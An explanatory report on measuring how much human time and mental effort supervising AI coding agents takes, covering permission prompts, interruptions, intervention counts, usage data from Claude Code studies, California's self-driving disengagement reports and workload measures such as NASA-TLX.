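# Measuring how much human supervision AI agents need

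## What supervising an agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools to take actions such as editing files, running programs, searching the web or sending messages. Most of what researchers know about supervising agents comes from programming, where developers hand work to products like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in a sample from customers who build on Anthropic's models.

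People still spend time on work they delegate to an agent. They write the instructions, approve actions, answer questions, read the result and fix what is wrong with it. The *oversight burden* is the human time and mental effort these tasks take. If it grows large enough, there is little reason to use an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that even effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they can work on their own.

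Engineers studied this arrangement long before language models existed, under the name *supervisory control*. A person starts, monitors and occasionally adjusts a process that a computer otherwise runs, as in an aircraft or a power plant. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff are, the less the manager has to be involved. The supervisor repeats five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Supervisors make small adjustments continually while monitoring, give new instructions less often, and apply what they have learned to planning only after long intervals.

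### One task from instruction to acceptance

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, tested how well Sheridan's five-step cycle fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The participants had seen Sheridan's steps before drawing, which probably made their diagrams more like his, so the places where they differed are more interesting.

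Suppose an engineer wants to let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. She starts by writing a plan, which also serves as the coding agent's instructions because the agent can act on ordinary prose. One of the developers in the study usually wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. The engineer might specify that refunds should appear as negative amounts and that the agent must not change the payment code. Some developers revise the plan with the agent several times before they let it begin.

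The agent then works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as gathering context, taking action and verifying results until the task is complete. A *turn* is one stretch of this work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or a person stops it. The engineer may have to come back before the work is done, for any of these reasons:

- A *permission prompt* is a request that she approve one action before the agent takes it, for instance installing a new software library.
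- With a *clarification question*, the agent stops itself to ask her something. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and diagnostic information (21%). Missing passwords and other access accounted for 12%.
- An *interruption* is her stopping the agent while it is working. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

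The rest of the time, the supervisor can do something else. Park and colleagues call this stage waiting and distinguish it from monitoring because their participants did. One participant planned the next task while waiting, and another watched YouTube. Waiting adds no supervision time, but switching from the agent back to other work does, because she has to remember where she was.

When the agent reports that it has finished, she reviews the work by reading the changed lines, running the tests and trying the download herself. Sheridan's cycle included this review in monitoring, but the developers saw it as a separate stage. One of them explained that no plan captures everything he wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and he can only see those guesses at this stage. If she finds a fault, she can tell the agent what to change or make the change herself. Developers made the change themselves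 when it was small or when explaining it would take longer.

Either way, she has to review the work again. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and heard that one requested fix can mean rereading all the code, because the agent may have changed other parts too. Once she is satisfied, she accepts the work. She may also record what she has learned in a file the agent reads before later tasks, so she doesn't have to explain it again.

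An *intervention* is any human input after the first instruction that changes what the agent does. Refusing permission, answering a question, interrupting the agent and correcting it all count, but approving what it was already going to do does not. Studies define the term differently, so a count of interventions means little without the study's definition.

### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

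Supervisors differ mainly in when they check the agent's work. The most cautious approve each action in advance. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, describes a Manual mode that stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI's Codex can be set to ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave a closed-off working area, or never. Approval in advance gives the supervisor a chance to prevent harm, but it interrupts her more than any other method. It also encourages *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after many routine ones.

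A second approach is to watch the agent as it acts and step in when something looks wrong. People seem to move toward this as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. The two trends are consistent, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt.

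Anthropic also takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents, and noticed trouble from indirect cues, such as an abnormally long run. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which left less to watch. An interruption shows that someone was looking at that moment, but it is little evidence that they watched the rest of the turn.

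Finally, a supervisor can leave the agent alone and check the finished work. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files freely and the person reads the changes later. The interviewed developers talked about this form of oversight most. Park and colleagues marked every passage about supervision in 30 Reddit threads and found the same emphasis, with 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may not match how they spend their time. Checking afterwards requires no attention during the run, but it comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer. Such actions appear to be rare, making up 0.8% of those in Anthropic's sample.

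Most people combine these methods, for example by approving a plan at the start and reviewing the code at the end. Software can also take over part of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The person sees far fewer permission prompts but still has to write the instructions and judge the result.

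### Adding up the burden

The oversight burden of a task is a sum:

burden = instructing + approving + answering and interrupting + getting back to one's own work + reviewing + correcting

Each term is measured in minutes of a person's time, which can change quite differently from elapsed time. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), developers who used an agent put in less effort but did not necessarily finish sooner. Counts of events must be converted to minutes before they can be added to the sum, because ten permission prompts might take a minute or half an hour. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts recordings of developers at work into fourteen activities, treats watching the agent and reviewing its output as separate activities, and never mixes the time spent on these activities with counts of events.

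Suppose the engineer delegates 20 such tasks over a full day, and each runs unattended for 60 minutes. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Part of the burden | What happens in an average task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | She writes the instructions | 3 |
| Approving | Ten permission prompts at 6 seconds each | 1 |
| Answering and interrupting | Two stops at 2 minutes each | 4 |
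| Getting back to her own work | One minute after each stop | 2 |
| Reviewing | She checks the finished work | 6 |
| Correcting | A quarter of tasks need 16 minutes | 4 |
| **Total** | | **20** |

Twenty tasks, at an average of 20 minutes each, take 400 minutes, or six hours and 40 minutes of her day. Fifteen of them need no correction and take 16 minutes each. The other five take 32 minutes each, or 160 minutes in total, because correcting the work and checking it again adds 16 minutes per task.

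The table has no row for watching because she leaves the agents alone while they run. Watching every minute would add an hour to each task and 20 hours to the day. The agents work 20 hours in total, so several have to run at once. The number of agents that one person can keep usefully working is the *fan-out*. It depends on the *neglect time*, which is how long an agent can work acceptably without human attention, and the *interaction time*, which is how long a person must attend to it before leaving it alone again.

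These are long tasks by the standards of early 2026. The engineer's agents stop twice in an hour of work, so their turns average 20 minutes. Anthropic measured a median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code, and in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, requests to write code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes.

Whether 20 minutes of supervision is a lot depends on how long the task would take without the agent. If she could add the invoice download herself in 15 minutes, delegating it wastes five minutes, but if it would take her three hours, delegating it saves most of that time. Sheridan and Hennessy saw the same limit in industrial systems, where an operator who does not trust the automation spends extra time checking it. Beyond some point, the operator would rather do the job by hand and is more efficient that way.

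### Burden and effectiveness

The burden of supervision is the human time it takes. Its *effectiveness* is usually measured by the *catch rate*, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. The burden can fall even when supervision becomes much less effective. Suppose the engineer gets a better agent that never needs correcting, and she reviews its work as before. Her burden falls from 20 minutes a task to 16. If she instead keeps the old agent and stops reviewing its work, she finds no faults to correct, and her burden falls to 10 minutes a task. Judged by burden alone, the second change is the bigger success, even though five faulty pieces of work now go out every day.

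A low burden can therefore mean either a reliable agent or a negligent supervisor, and nobody can tell which from the minutes alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, partly because the overseer is usually also the user. The engineer wants her invoice feature finished, but she is also supposed to delay it if something is wrong. Approval rates are similarly hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but a careful person would also approve most of them if most were harmless.

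A high burden doesn't prove that supervision is good either. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer to help. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer only added to the workload.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

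Monitoring and taking over are both harder than they look. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but the operator's skills have faded for lack of practice. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one. Bainbridge also cites laboratory studies of monitoring in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is not clear how the operator is supposed to judge those decisions.

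Some of this applies less to coding agents. Finished code can sit untouched until somebody has time to read it and run the tests, while a chemical reaction continues whether or not the operator has caught up. The half-hour limit is a problem for an engineer watching a quiet agent, but much less so for one reading its code. If the agent can take an irreversible step during a run, though, the engineer is in much the same position as the plant operator.

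Bainbridge's other point, that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, applies more directly. Suppose a better agent learns to handle the simpler of the engineer's two stops by itself. In theory, she saves three minutes a task, two for the stop and one for getting back to her own work. But the remaining stop is the harder one, and she will have seen less of the agent's work before reaching it, so it may well take longer than the two minutes in the table.

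## Counting how often people are involved

Measuring the minutes people spend on supervision takes some effort, but agents already keep logs that anyone can use to count how often a person was involved. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes one of these logs. Each user message starts a new record, and the actions the agent takes in response are listed under it. For an action that needed permission, the log also records how long the agent waited and whether permission was granted.

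To get a number from this log, an analyst has to decide which events to count, which of them are interventions, and what to divide the total by. Each choice can change the result severalfold.

### Choosing the events

For each task in the invoice example, the engineer answers ten permission prompts and deals with two stops. That makes 12 contacts per task and 240 over her 20 tasks, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour day. This count leaves out the instructions she writes beforehand and the review she does afterwards, because she can choose when to do those. Including them and the five corrections would bring the total to 285.

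Approvals are easy to miscount because a log can contain many that no person gave. A developer can write a rule that allows certain commands in advance, and the software then approves them without asking. Claude Code labels each permission decision with its source, and Anthropic lists separate labels for decisions from a settings file, an automatic script and the user. An analyst who ignored these labels would overestimate how often developers with many automatic rules approve commands themselves.

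Messages to an agent can also come from software. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a person worked with coding agents to make low-level programs run faster, and a script automatically sent the agent back to work 59 times when the agent tried to stop. *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions, excludes any data that appeared to come from a bot.

By default, Claude Code's log also leaves out the text of the user's messages, so an analyst can see that the user typed something but not whether it was "thanks" or "you deleted the wrong file".

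### Deciding what counts as an intervention

Under the definition given earlier, the engineer's 40 stops a day count as interventions, but her 200 approvals do not. Her five corrections also count if she has the agent make them, which brings the day's total to 45 interventions, compared with 240 contacts.

Published definitions vary just as much. The person in *Ask, Don't Equip* sent 162 messages, of which 36% were directives, 27% questions, 19% approvals, 12% corrections and 7% goals. An analyst could count all 162 as interventions, leave out the approvals and count 132, or count only the 19 corrections. Twelve of those corrections were phrased as questions, so a search for blunt statements would miss most of them. Every large gain in speed in this project followed a question in which the person either directed the agent to a different part of the system or rejected its claim to have reached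 a limit.

New information is another borderline case. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as pushback only if it reacts against the agent's work or claims. Answering the agent's question or adding information the agent could not have had does not count. *SWE-chat* has a broader category of correction, which includes missing context and requirements that change during the task. If the engineer tells the agent that the accounts department now wants a different date format, her message is pushback under the broader definition but not the narrower one, although it takes her the same time to write.

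A count also depends on where one intervention ends and the next begins. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, so someone who takes over the browser and clicks 30 times has intervened once. The paper therefore also reports the ratio of human steps to agent steps and how often the agent gets control back. Without the second figure, someone who gives up on the agent and finishes the job alone would look like a supervisor who hardly had to step in.

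Some studies don't count very short interventions. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports 29 interventions of roughly five minutes each, with between one and 11 per program. The count excludes four repairs, such as restarting a frozen agent, because they took only seconds. The paper lists these separately, and including them brings the total to 33.

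### Choosing the denominator

The next step is to divide the count by an amount of work. If each of the engineer's tasks takes the agent 200 actions, her 240 contacts produce these rates:

| Denominator | Amount in her day | Contacts per unit | What else changes the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 4,000 | 0.06 | It falls if the agent works in smaller steps |
| Turn | 60 | 4 | It rises if the agent works longer before stopping |
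| Task | 20 | 12 | It rises if she delegates larger tasks |
| Agent-hour | 20 | 12 | It rises if the agent works faster |
| Person-day | 1 | 240 | It rises if she delegates more tasks |

The rates per task and per agent-hour are equal here only because each task takes an hour. If a faster agent needs 30 minutes for the same work, there are 24 contacts per agent-hour but still 12 per task. The engineer is no busier unless she delegates more tasks. If she delegates 40 a day instead of 20, she gets 480 contacts a day, one every minute.

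The right denominator depends on the question. Contacts per task are useful for comparing two agents on the same work, and contacts per agent-hour are useful for estimating how many agents one person can run. Contacts per person-day come closest to what the engineer experiences. Contacts per action are the easiest to misread, because an agent that takes more actions to do the same job appears to need less supervision.

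### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy analyzed millions of interactions from two sources: Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could only examine actions one at a time and had no reliable way to group them into sessions. They sampled 998,481 of these API actions.

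The median turn in Claude Code stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the product more or tried more ambitious tasks. Anthropic suggests that the later fall may have come from an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

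The study found that full auto-approval roughly doubles by 750 sessions and that interruptions rise from 5% to around 9% of turns. Both findings come from comparing users who had completed different numbers of sessions. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone among them who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared five months later must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start, so the comparison does not prove that people become more trusting with practice.

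Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Besides the reasons given earlier, it stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) or to get approval before acting (11%). Users also interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Those three reasons account for 19% of interruptions and none implies a mistake by the agent, so the interruption rate does not measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

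Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline and the finding that experienced users interrupt more can both be true, because the two figures describe different people, and one is measured per session and the other per turn. They probably also count different events. Anthropic's economic research found about four turns in a typical Claude Code session, so interrupting 9% of turns would mean about one interruption every three sessions. Either the staff's sessions were far longer than usual, or "interventions" included much more than interruptions.

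Anthropic estimated that humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the public API for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says the likely reasons for the gap are that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

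Both percentages rely on Claude's judgment of whether a human was involved in each action, and Claude overcounted. The researchers checked its judgments by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates a forum reads text that people wrote, even though nobody is supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. The 20-point gap between them is less certain than either figure, because Claude may have overcounted more on one kind of task than on the other. The estimates could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

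The sample also gives more weight to busy agents. One agent that takes 1,000 actions counts as much as 100 agents that take ten each. The 87% figure is therefore a share of actions, not of agents or companies.

### An independent count

*SWE-chat* counted some of the same events in Claude Code sessions that open-source developers had chosen to make public, and found the opposite order from Anthropic. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, while Claude stopped to ask a question in about 3%. Different definitions may explain part of this. The paper's example of a clarification question is a special tool that shows the user a list of options, so a question at the end of an ordinary reply may not have counted. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords and test results, which an agent could easily make in an ordinary reply.

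*SWE-chat* also measures how often users complained after the agent had finished a turn. They pushed back in this way in about 46% of turns, and either pushed back or interrupted in 50.2%. Interruptions therefore made up less than a tenth of users' objections, and counting only interruptions would make developers seem far happier with their agents than they were.

The pushback figure depends on another AI classifier, which agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test messages when it only had to decide whether a message was pushback. If it made mistakes at the same rate in both directions, the true share would be about 43%, which hardly changes the finding. The same error rate would seriously distort the count of a rare event. If users really pushed back in 5% of turns, the classifier would label 24% of turns as pushback, and most of those labels would be wrong. Interruption counts avoid this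 problem because Claude Code logs a marker whenever a user stops it.

### From one turn to many

A rate of 5% per turn sounds low, but turns add up quickly. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in *n* turns is:

chance = 1 − (1 − rate per turn)ⁿ

Over 20 turns, an interruption rate of 5% per turn gives a 64% chance of at least one interruption, and a rate of 9% gives 85%. The expected number of interruptions is 1 at the 5% rate and 1.8 at the 9% rate. For a typical session of four turns, the chances of at least one interruption are 19% and 31%.

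Real turns are not independent, because a session that has started badly is likely to continue badly. Suppose users never interrupt half of all sessions, but interrupt 10% of turns in the other half. The average is still 5% of turns, but the chance that a 20-turn session contains an interruption drops from 64% to 44%. More sessions are free of interruptions than the formula predicts, and the rest have more interruptions each. Analysts who have whole sessions should count the affected ones directly and use the formula only for studies that publish just a rate per turn.

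### Why counts can mislead

A count gives the same weight to approving a harmless command and stopping the agent from deleting a database. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Because there are so many permission prompts, a count that combines the two mostly reflects the decisions that people scrutinize least.

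In the running example, permission prompts make up 200 of the 240 daily contacts but take only 20 of the 400 minutes. If the engineer turned them all off, her contacts would fall by 83%, to one every 12 minutes, but her burden would fall by only 5%. An agent that needed no corrections would leave the number of contacts at 240 and save her 80 minutes a day, four times as much as turning off the prompts.

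The product's design also affects the count. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be users eventually changing the default. In *SWE-chat*, the step in which Claude presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A product with no planning step might have fewer interruptions because users have no convenient moment to object.

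A change in who uses the product can shift the average even if nobody behaves differently. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose newcomers interrupt 5% of turns, experienced users interrupt 9%, and each group accounts for half of all turns. The overall rate is 7%. If the newcomers' share of turns rises to three quarters, the overall rate falls to 6%. Reporting each group separately would avoid the false impression that people are supervising less.

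*SWE-chat*'s sample has changed in a similar way. Between its April and September 2026 releases, it grew from 205 code repositories to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. A difference between the two releases could come from the new projects and products rather than from a change in how people supervise agents.

A new default can also make later counts impossible to compare with earlier ones. This happened in August 2026, when auto mode took over most approvals in Claude Code. Any count of permission prompts that spans that date should report the periods before and after it separately.

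### California's disengagement reports

California spent more than a decade counting how often people took control of self-driving cars. From 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of every "disengagement". Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations defined this as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reported the results for the year to November 30, 2025, which covered more than 9 million test miles.

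The DMV warned that the disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although anyone could use them to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The reports covered tests in different places and conditions, and drivers had to judge whether safety required them to act. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software. If one tells its drivers to take over at every construction site and the other tells them to wait for a clear fault, the first might report 50 disengagements and the second five, which would make the more cautious company look ten times worse.

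The definition's scope was also unclear. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the DMV said the old reports covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is much broader than the regulation's wording.

The reports also left out cars that had moved from testing to deployment, the stage at which companies can offer them to the public. If a company deployed its most reliable cars, its report would cover only the less reliable ones, so its disengagement rate could get worse even as its technology improved.

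The DMV dropped the reports because it believed they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the new events for test vehicles, and *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a DMV memo to manufacturers, sets out who reports what and when. Monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

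| Event or quantity | What companies report | When |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Monthly for tests with a driver; quarterly for deployed cars whose user must be ready to take over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane; the report includes how long it was there | Monthly for driverless tests; quarterly for deployed cars |
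| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, at over 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Monthly, for tests only |
| Distance | Miles traveled | Monthly for tests; quarterly for deployed cars |
| Collision | The details that federal crash reporting requires | Within days, with later updates |
| Police notice | An officer alleges a traffic violation | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer requests priority |

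A takeover now counts only if a malfunction caused it. Companies must explain the cause of each failure in plain language, and they cannot omit a failure on the grounds that a simulation predicts no crash would have followed. Someone still has to judge whether the system was driving "reliably", but the car's instruments can measure hard braking without such a judgment. A software team could similarly log failed tests or crashes after release alongside its interventions, since tests fail and software crashes whether or not anyone is paying attention.

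The new rules are a better guide to safety but would be a worse guide to oversight burden, because a precautionary takeover takes up the driver's attention even if it reveals little about the software. Even the old count missed most of that burden, since California expects a test driver to monitor the road and the system throughout the trip. An hour of testing therefore takes an hour of human attention, however often the driver takes over.

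## Measuring the time and mental effort of each involvement

An analyst can calculate the total time spent on involvements by multiplying their number by the mean time each one takes. If an engineer answers ten permission prompts, nine in 4 seconds each and one in 24 seconds, she spends 60 seconds in total, which is ten times the mean of 6 seconds. Multiplying by the median of 4 seconds would give only 40 seconds. The median usually understates the total because most prompts are quick and a few are very slow.

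Supervision takes mental effort as well as time, and some minutes are more tiring than others. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the work of checking an AI system's output from the mental effort of processing it. Researchers can time the checking, and they measure the mental effort with questionnaires, reaction tests and body sensors.

### Timing one stop

Claude Code's log records how long the agent waited, but not how much time the person spent on the interruption. Suppose an agent working on the invoice download asks at 10:00 whether to include canceled invoices. The engineer, who is writing other code, opens the question at 10:07, answers it at 10:09 and makes her next change to her own code at 10:10. The log shows that the agent sat idle for nine minutes, but the interruption took three minutes of her time, two to answer and one to get back to her code. Measuring those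 three minutes requires something like a screen recording, which shows when she opened the question and when she was working again.

Her two stops take 6 minutes per task, including a minute after each to get back to her work. If the agent asked both questions at once, she would have to get back to work only once, and the task would take 5 minutes of her time. Over 20 tasks, that would cut her daily burden from 400 minutes to 380, even though she would answer just as many questions. This only works if the agent can do something useful while it holds its first question.

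The original table includes no time for getting back to work after a permission prompt. That is fair if she is already looking at the agent. If each prompt pulls her away from something else and she needs 15 seconds to resume, ten prompts take 3.5 minutes per task instead of 1 minute. Her daily burden rises to 450 minutes, and turning off the prompts would save 70 minutes a day instead of 20.

Some of her attention may also go to agents that need nothing from her. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. The interviewees found waits hard to predict, and one said that an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven said they switched to other work during waits, and ten said they often watched the agent. Pu and colleagues point out that people who switch away still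 have to keep track of the agent, which may finish, stall or ask for help at any moment. Checking on an agent that turns out to be fine takes time, but a log of prompts and questions doesn't record these checks.

### How long it takes to resume

Psychologists call the time it takes to get back to an interrupted task the *resumption lag*. In a typical experiment, a person works on a computer task until a second task takes over the screen. The lag runs from the end of the second task to the person's first action in the original one. *Memory for Goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) attributes the lag to the goal fading from memory while the person attends to something else. A cue, such as a half-finished line of code, helps the person recall the goal.

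In the laboratory the lag is usually a few seconds, since the tasks are simple and everything the person needs is on the screen, but programmers take longer. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2009) analyzed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions. Programmers who broke off while editing a piece of code started editing again within a minute only about 10% of the time. Many looked through other parts of the program first. Some of that reading is useful work, so the time to the first edit overstates the time lost to the interruption. Even so, one minute is probably too short if the engineer was in the middle of difficult code.

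The best-known figure is much higher: articles about productivity often claim that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to recover from an interruption. Many cite Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, which does not contain that figure. Its participants finished their task faster when they were interrupted, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

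An earlier study of office workers by Mark, González and Harris (2005) did find a similar number. When people returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after about 25 minutes on average. But that time includes the interruption itself and any other tasks they did before returning, so it is weak evidence of how long they needed to regain their concentration.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) repeats another set of figures, from a 2024 paper by Meyer and colleagues: 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. An analyst would need to know when timing started and what counted as recovery before using figures like these.

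The choice of lag greatly affects the engineer's estimated burden in the running example. With a lag of 10 minutes, it would be 38 minutes per task, or 12 hours and 40 minutes a day for her 20 tasks. With a lag of 23 minutes, it would be 64 minutes per task, or more than 21 hours a day. Either she could not work this way, or a typical two-minute question takes up less of her time than that.

### Asking people how hard the work was

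The standard questionnaire for mental effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. A high score on the performance scale means the person thinks they did badly.

In the original version, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. Suppose the engineer fills in the questionnaire after a day of supervising:

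| Scale | What it asks about | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding and remembering | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | Bodily effort | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | How badly she thinks she did | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 65 | 4 |
| Frustration | Stress and annoyance | 40 | 1 |

Her plain average is 45, and her weighted score is 59. The difference comes largely from physical demand, which pulls down the plain average for almost any desk job. A plain average from one study therefore can't be compared with a weighted score from another. People also use the scales differently, so the safest comparison is between two ratings from the same person.

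NASA-TLX is cheap and needs no equipment, but it relies on memory and gives one score for a whole stretch of work, so it can't show whether the second stop was harder than the first. It also doesn't separate useful effort from wasted effort. Pu and colleagues gave 16 people a side chat that, while they waited, pointed out decisions the agent was making. The participants felt less distracted and more involved, but their perceived mental workload went up. They welcomed some of the extra thinking, but some of it went into working out what the suggestions meant.

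Reported mental effort also depends on which part of the job the question covers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said that agents reduced their workload, yet many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. Both can be true if the agent takes over more work than the supervision adds. A survey that asked only about overall workload would have missed the second finding. Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions instead of using a validated scale, so their results can't be compared with NASA-TLX scores.

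### Testing spare attention

Another way to measure mental effort is to give people a second, trivial task and see how well they do it. The more attention the main task takes, the slower they respond. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 computer science students who read short pieces of Java code, half of them with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button on their thumb when they felt it. After each piece of code, they took a short quiz without the chatbot.

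The students' reactions were 11.2% slower in the rounds with AI. The gap was 12.7% while they were reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was no longer available. Their self-reported workload (NASA-TLX) did not differ significantly, and White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort.

That conclusion is less secure than the reaction-time result. The experiment collected 8,048 usable button presses but at most 120 questionnaires, and each questionnaire covered the quiz as well as the reading, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in how hard the work felt. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, especially since they can give a more favorable picture. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) cites a questionnaire study by Vella and Blincoe in which developers generally thought that AI assistants helped with their cognitive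 load.

Reaction tests also have limits. Typing interferes with pressing the button, so White and colleagues had to discard responses from periods when students typed to the chatbot. The test also measures how much attention people use, but not what they gain from it. In this study, quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without, but so many students scored near the maximum that the quiz could hardly have detected a benefit. Slower reactions also cannot be converted into minutes, and an 11% slower button press does not mean an 11% greater oversight burden.

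Eye and heart measurements require no extra work from the person. As mental effort rises, pupils tend to widen and the time between heartbeats tends to vary less. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and the heart responds to movement, caffeine and stress. White and colleagues note that eye trackers and recordings of brain activity are often expensive, hard to calibrate and sensitive to noise. Even a perfect sensor would show only that the engineer was under strain, so someone would still have to find out whether the agent or her own code was the cause.

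### Interruptions from robots and from colleagues

An agent's question and a colleague's message may not be equally disruptive. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar difference with 39 people who had never used a robot monitoring system. About half watched video from four mobile robots and the rest from nine. They had to report any robot that stopped, drove in circles or kept turning from side to side.

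Each person did this under three conditions, with two minutes of monitoring in each. In one condition, nothing interrupted them. In another, notifications took them to a separate screen, where they answered questions about a robot that might have a fault. In the third, they responded to notifications by retyping a short message to a colleague. The order of the conditions varied from person to person.

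People who watched nine robots reported a smaller share of the faults and took longer to report them. The interruptions had no detectable effect on either measure (p = 0.81 for the share and p = 0.95 for the speed, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). But the design made such an effect hard to detect. If a robot developed a fault during an interruption, timing started only when the person came back. People could also spot the faults from the robots' current movements, so they had little to remember, whereas an engineer who returns to half-written code has to recall what she was trying to do.

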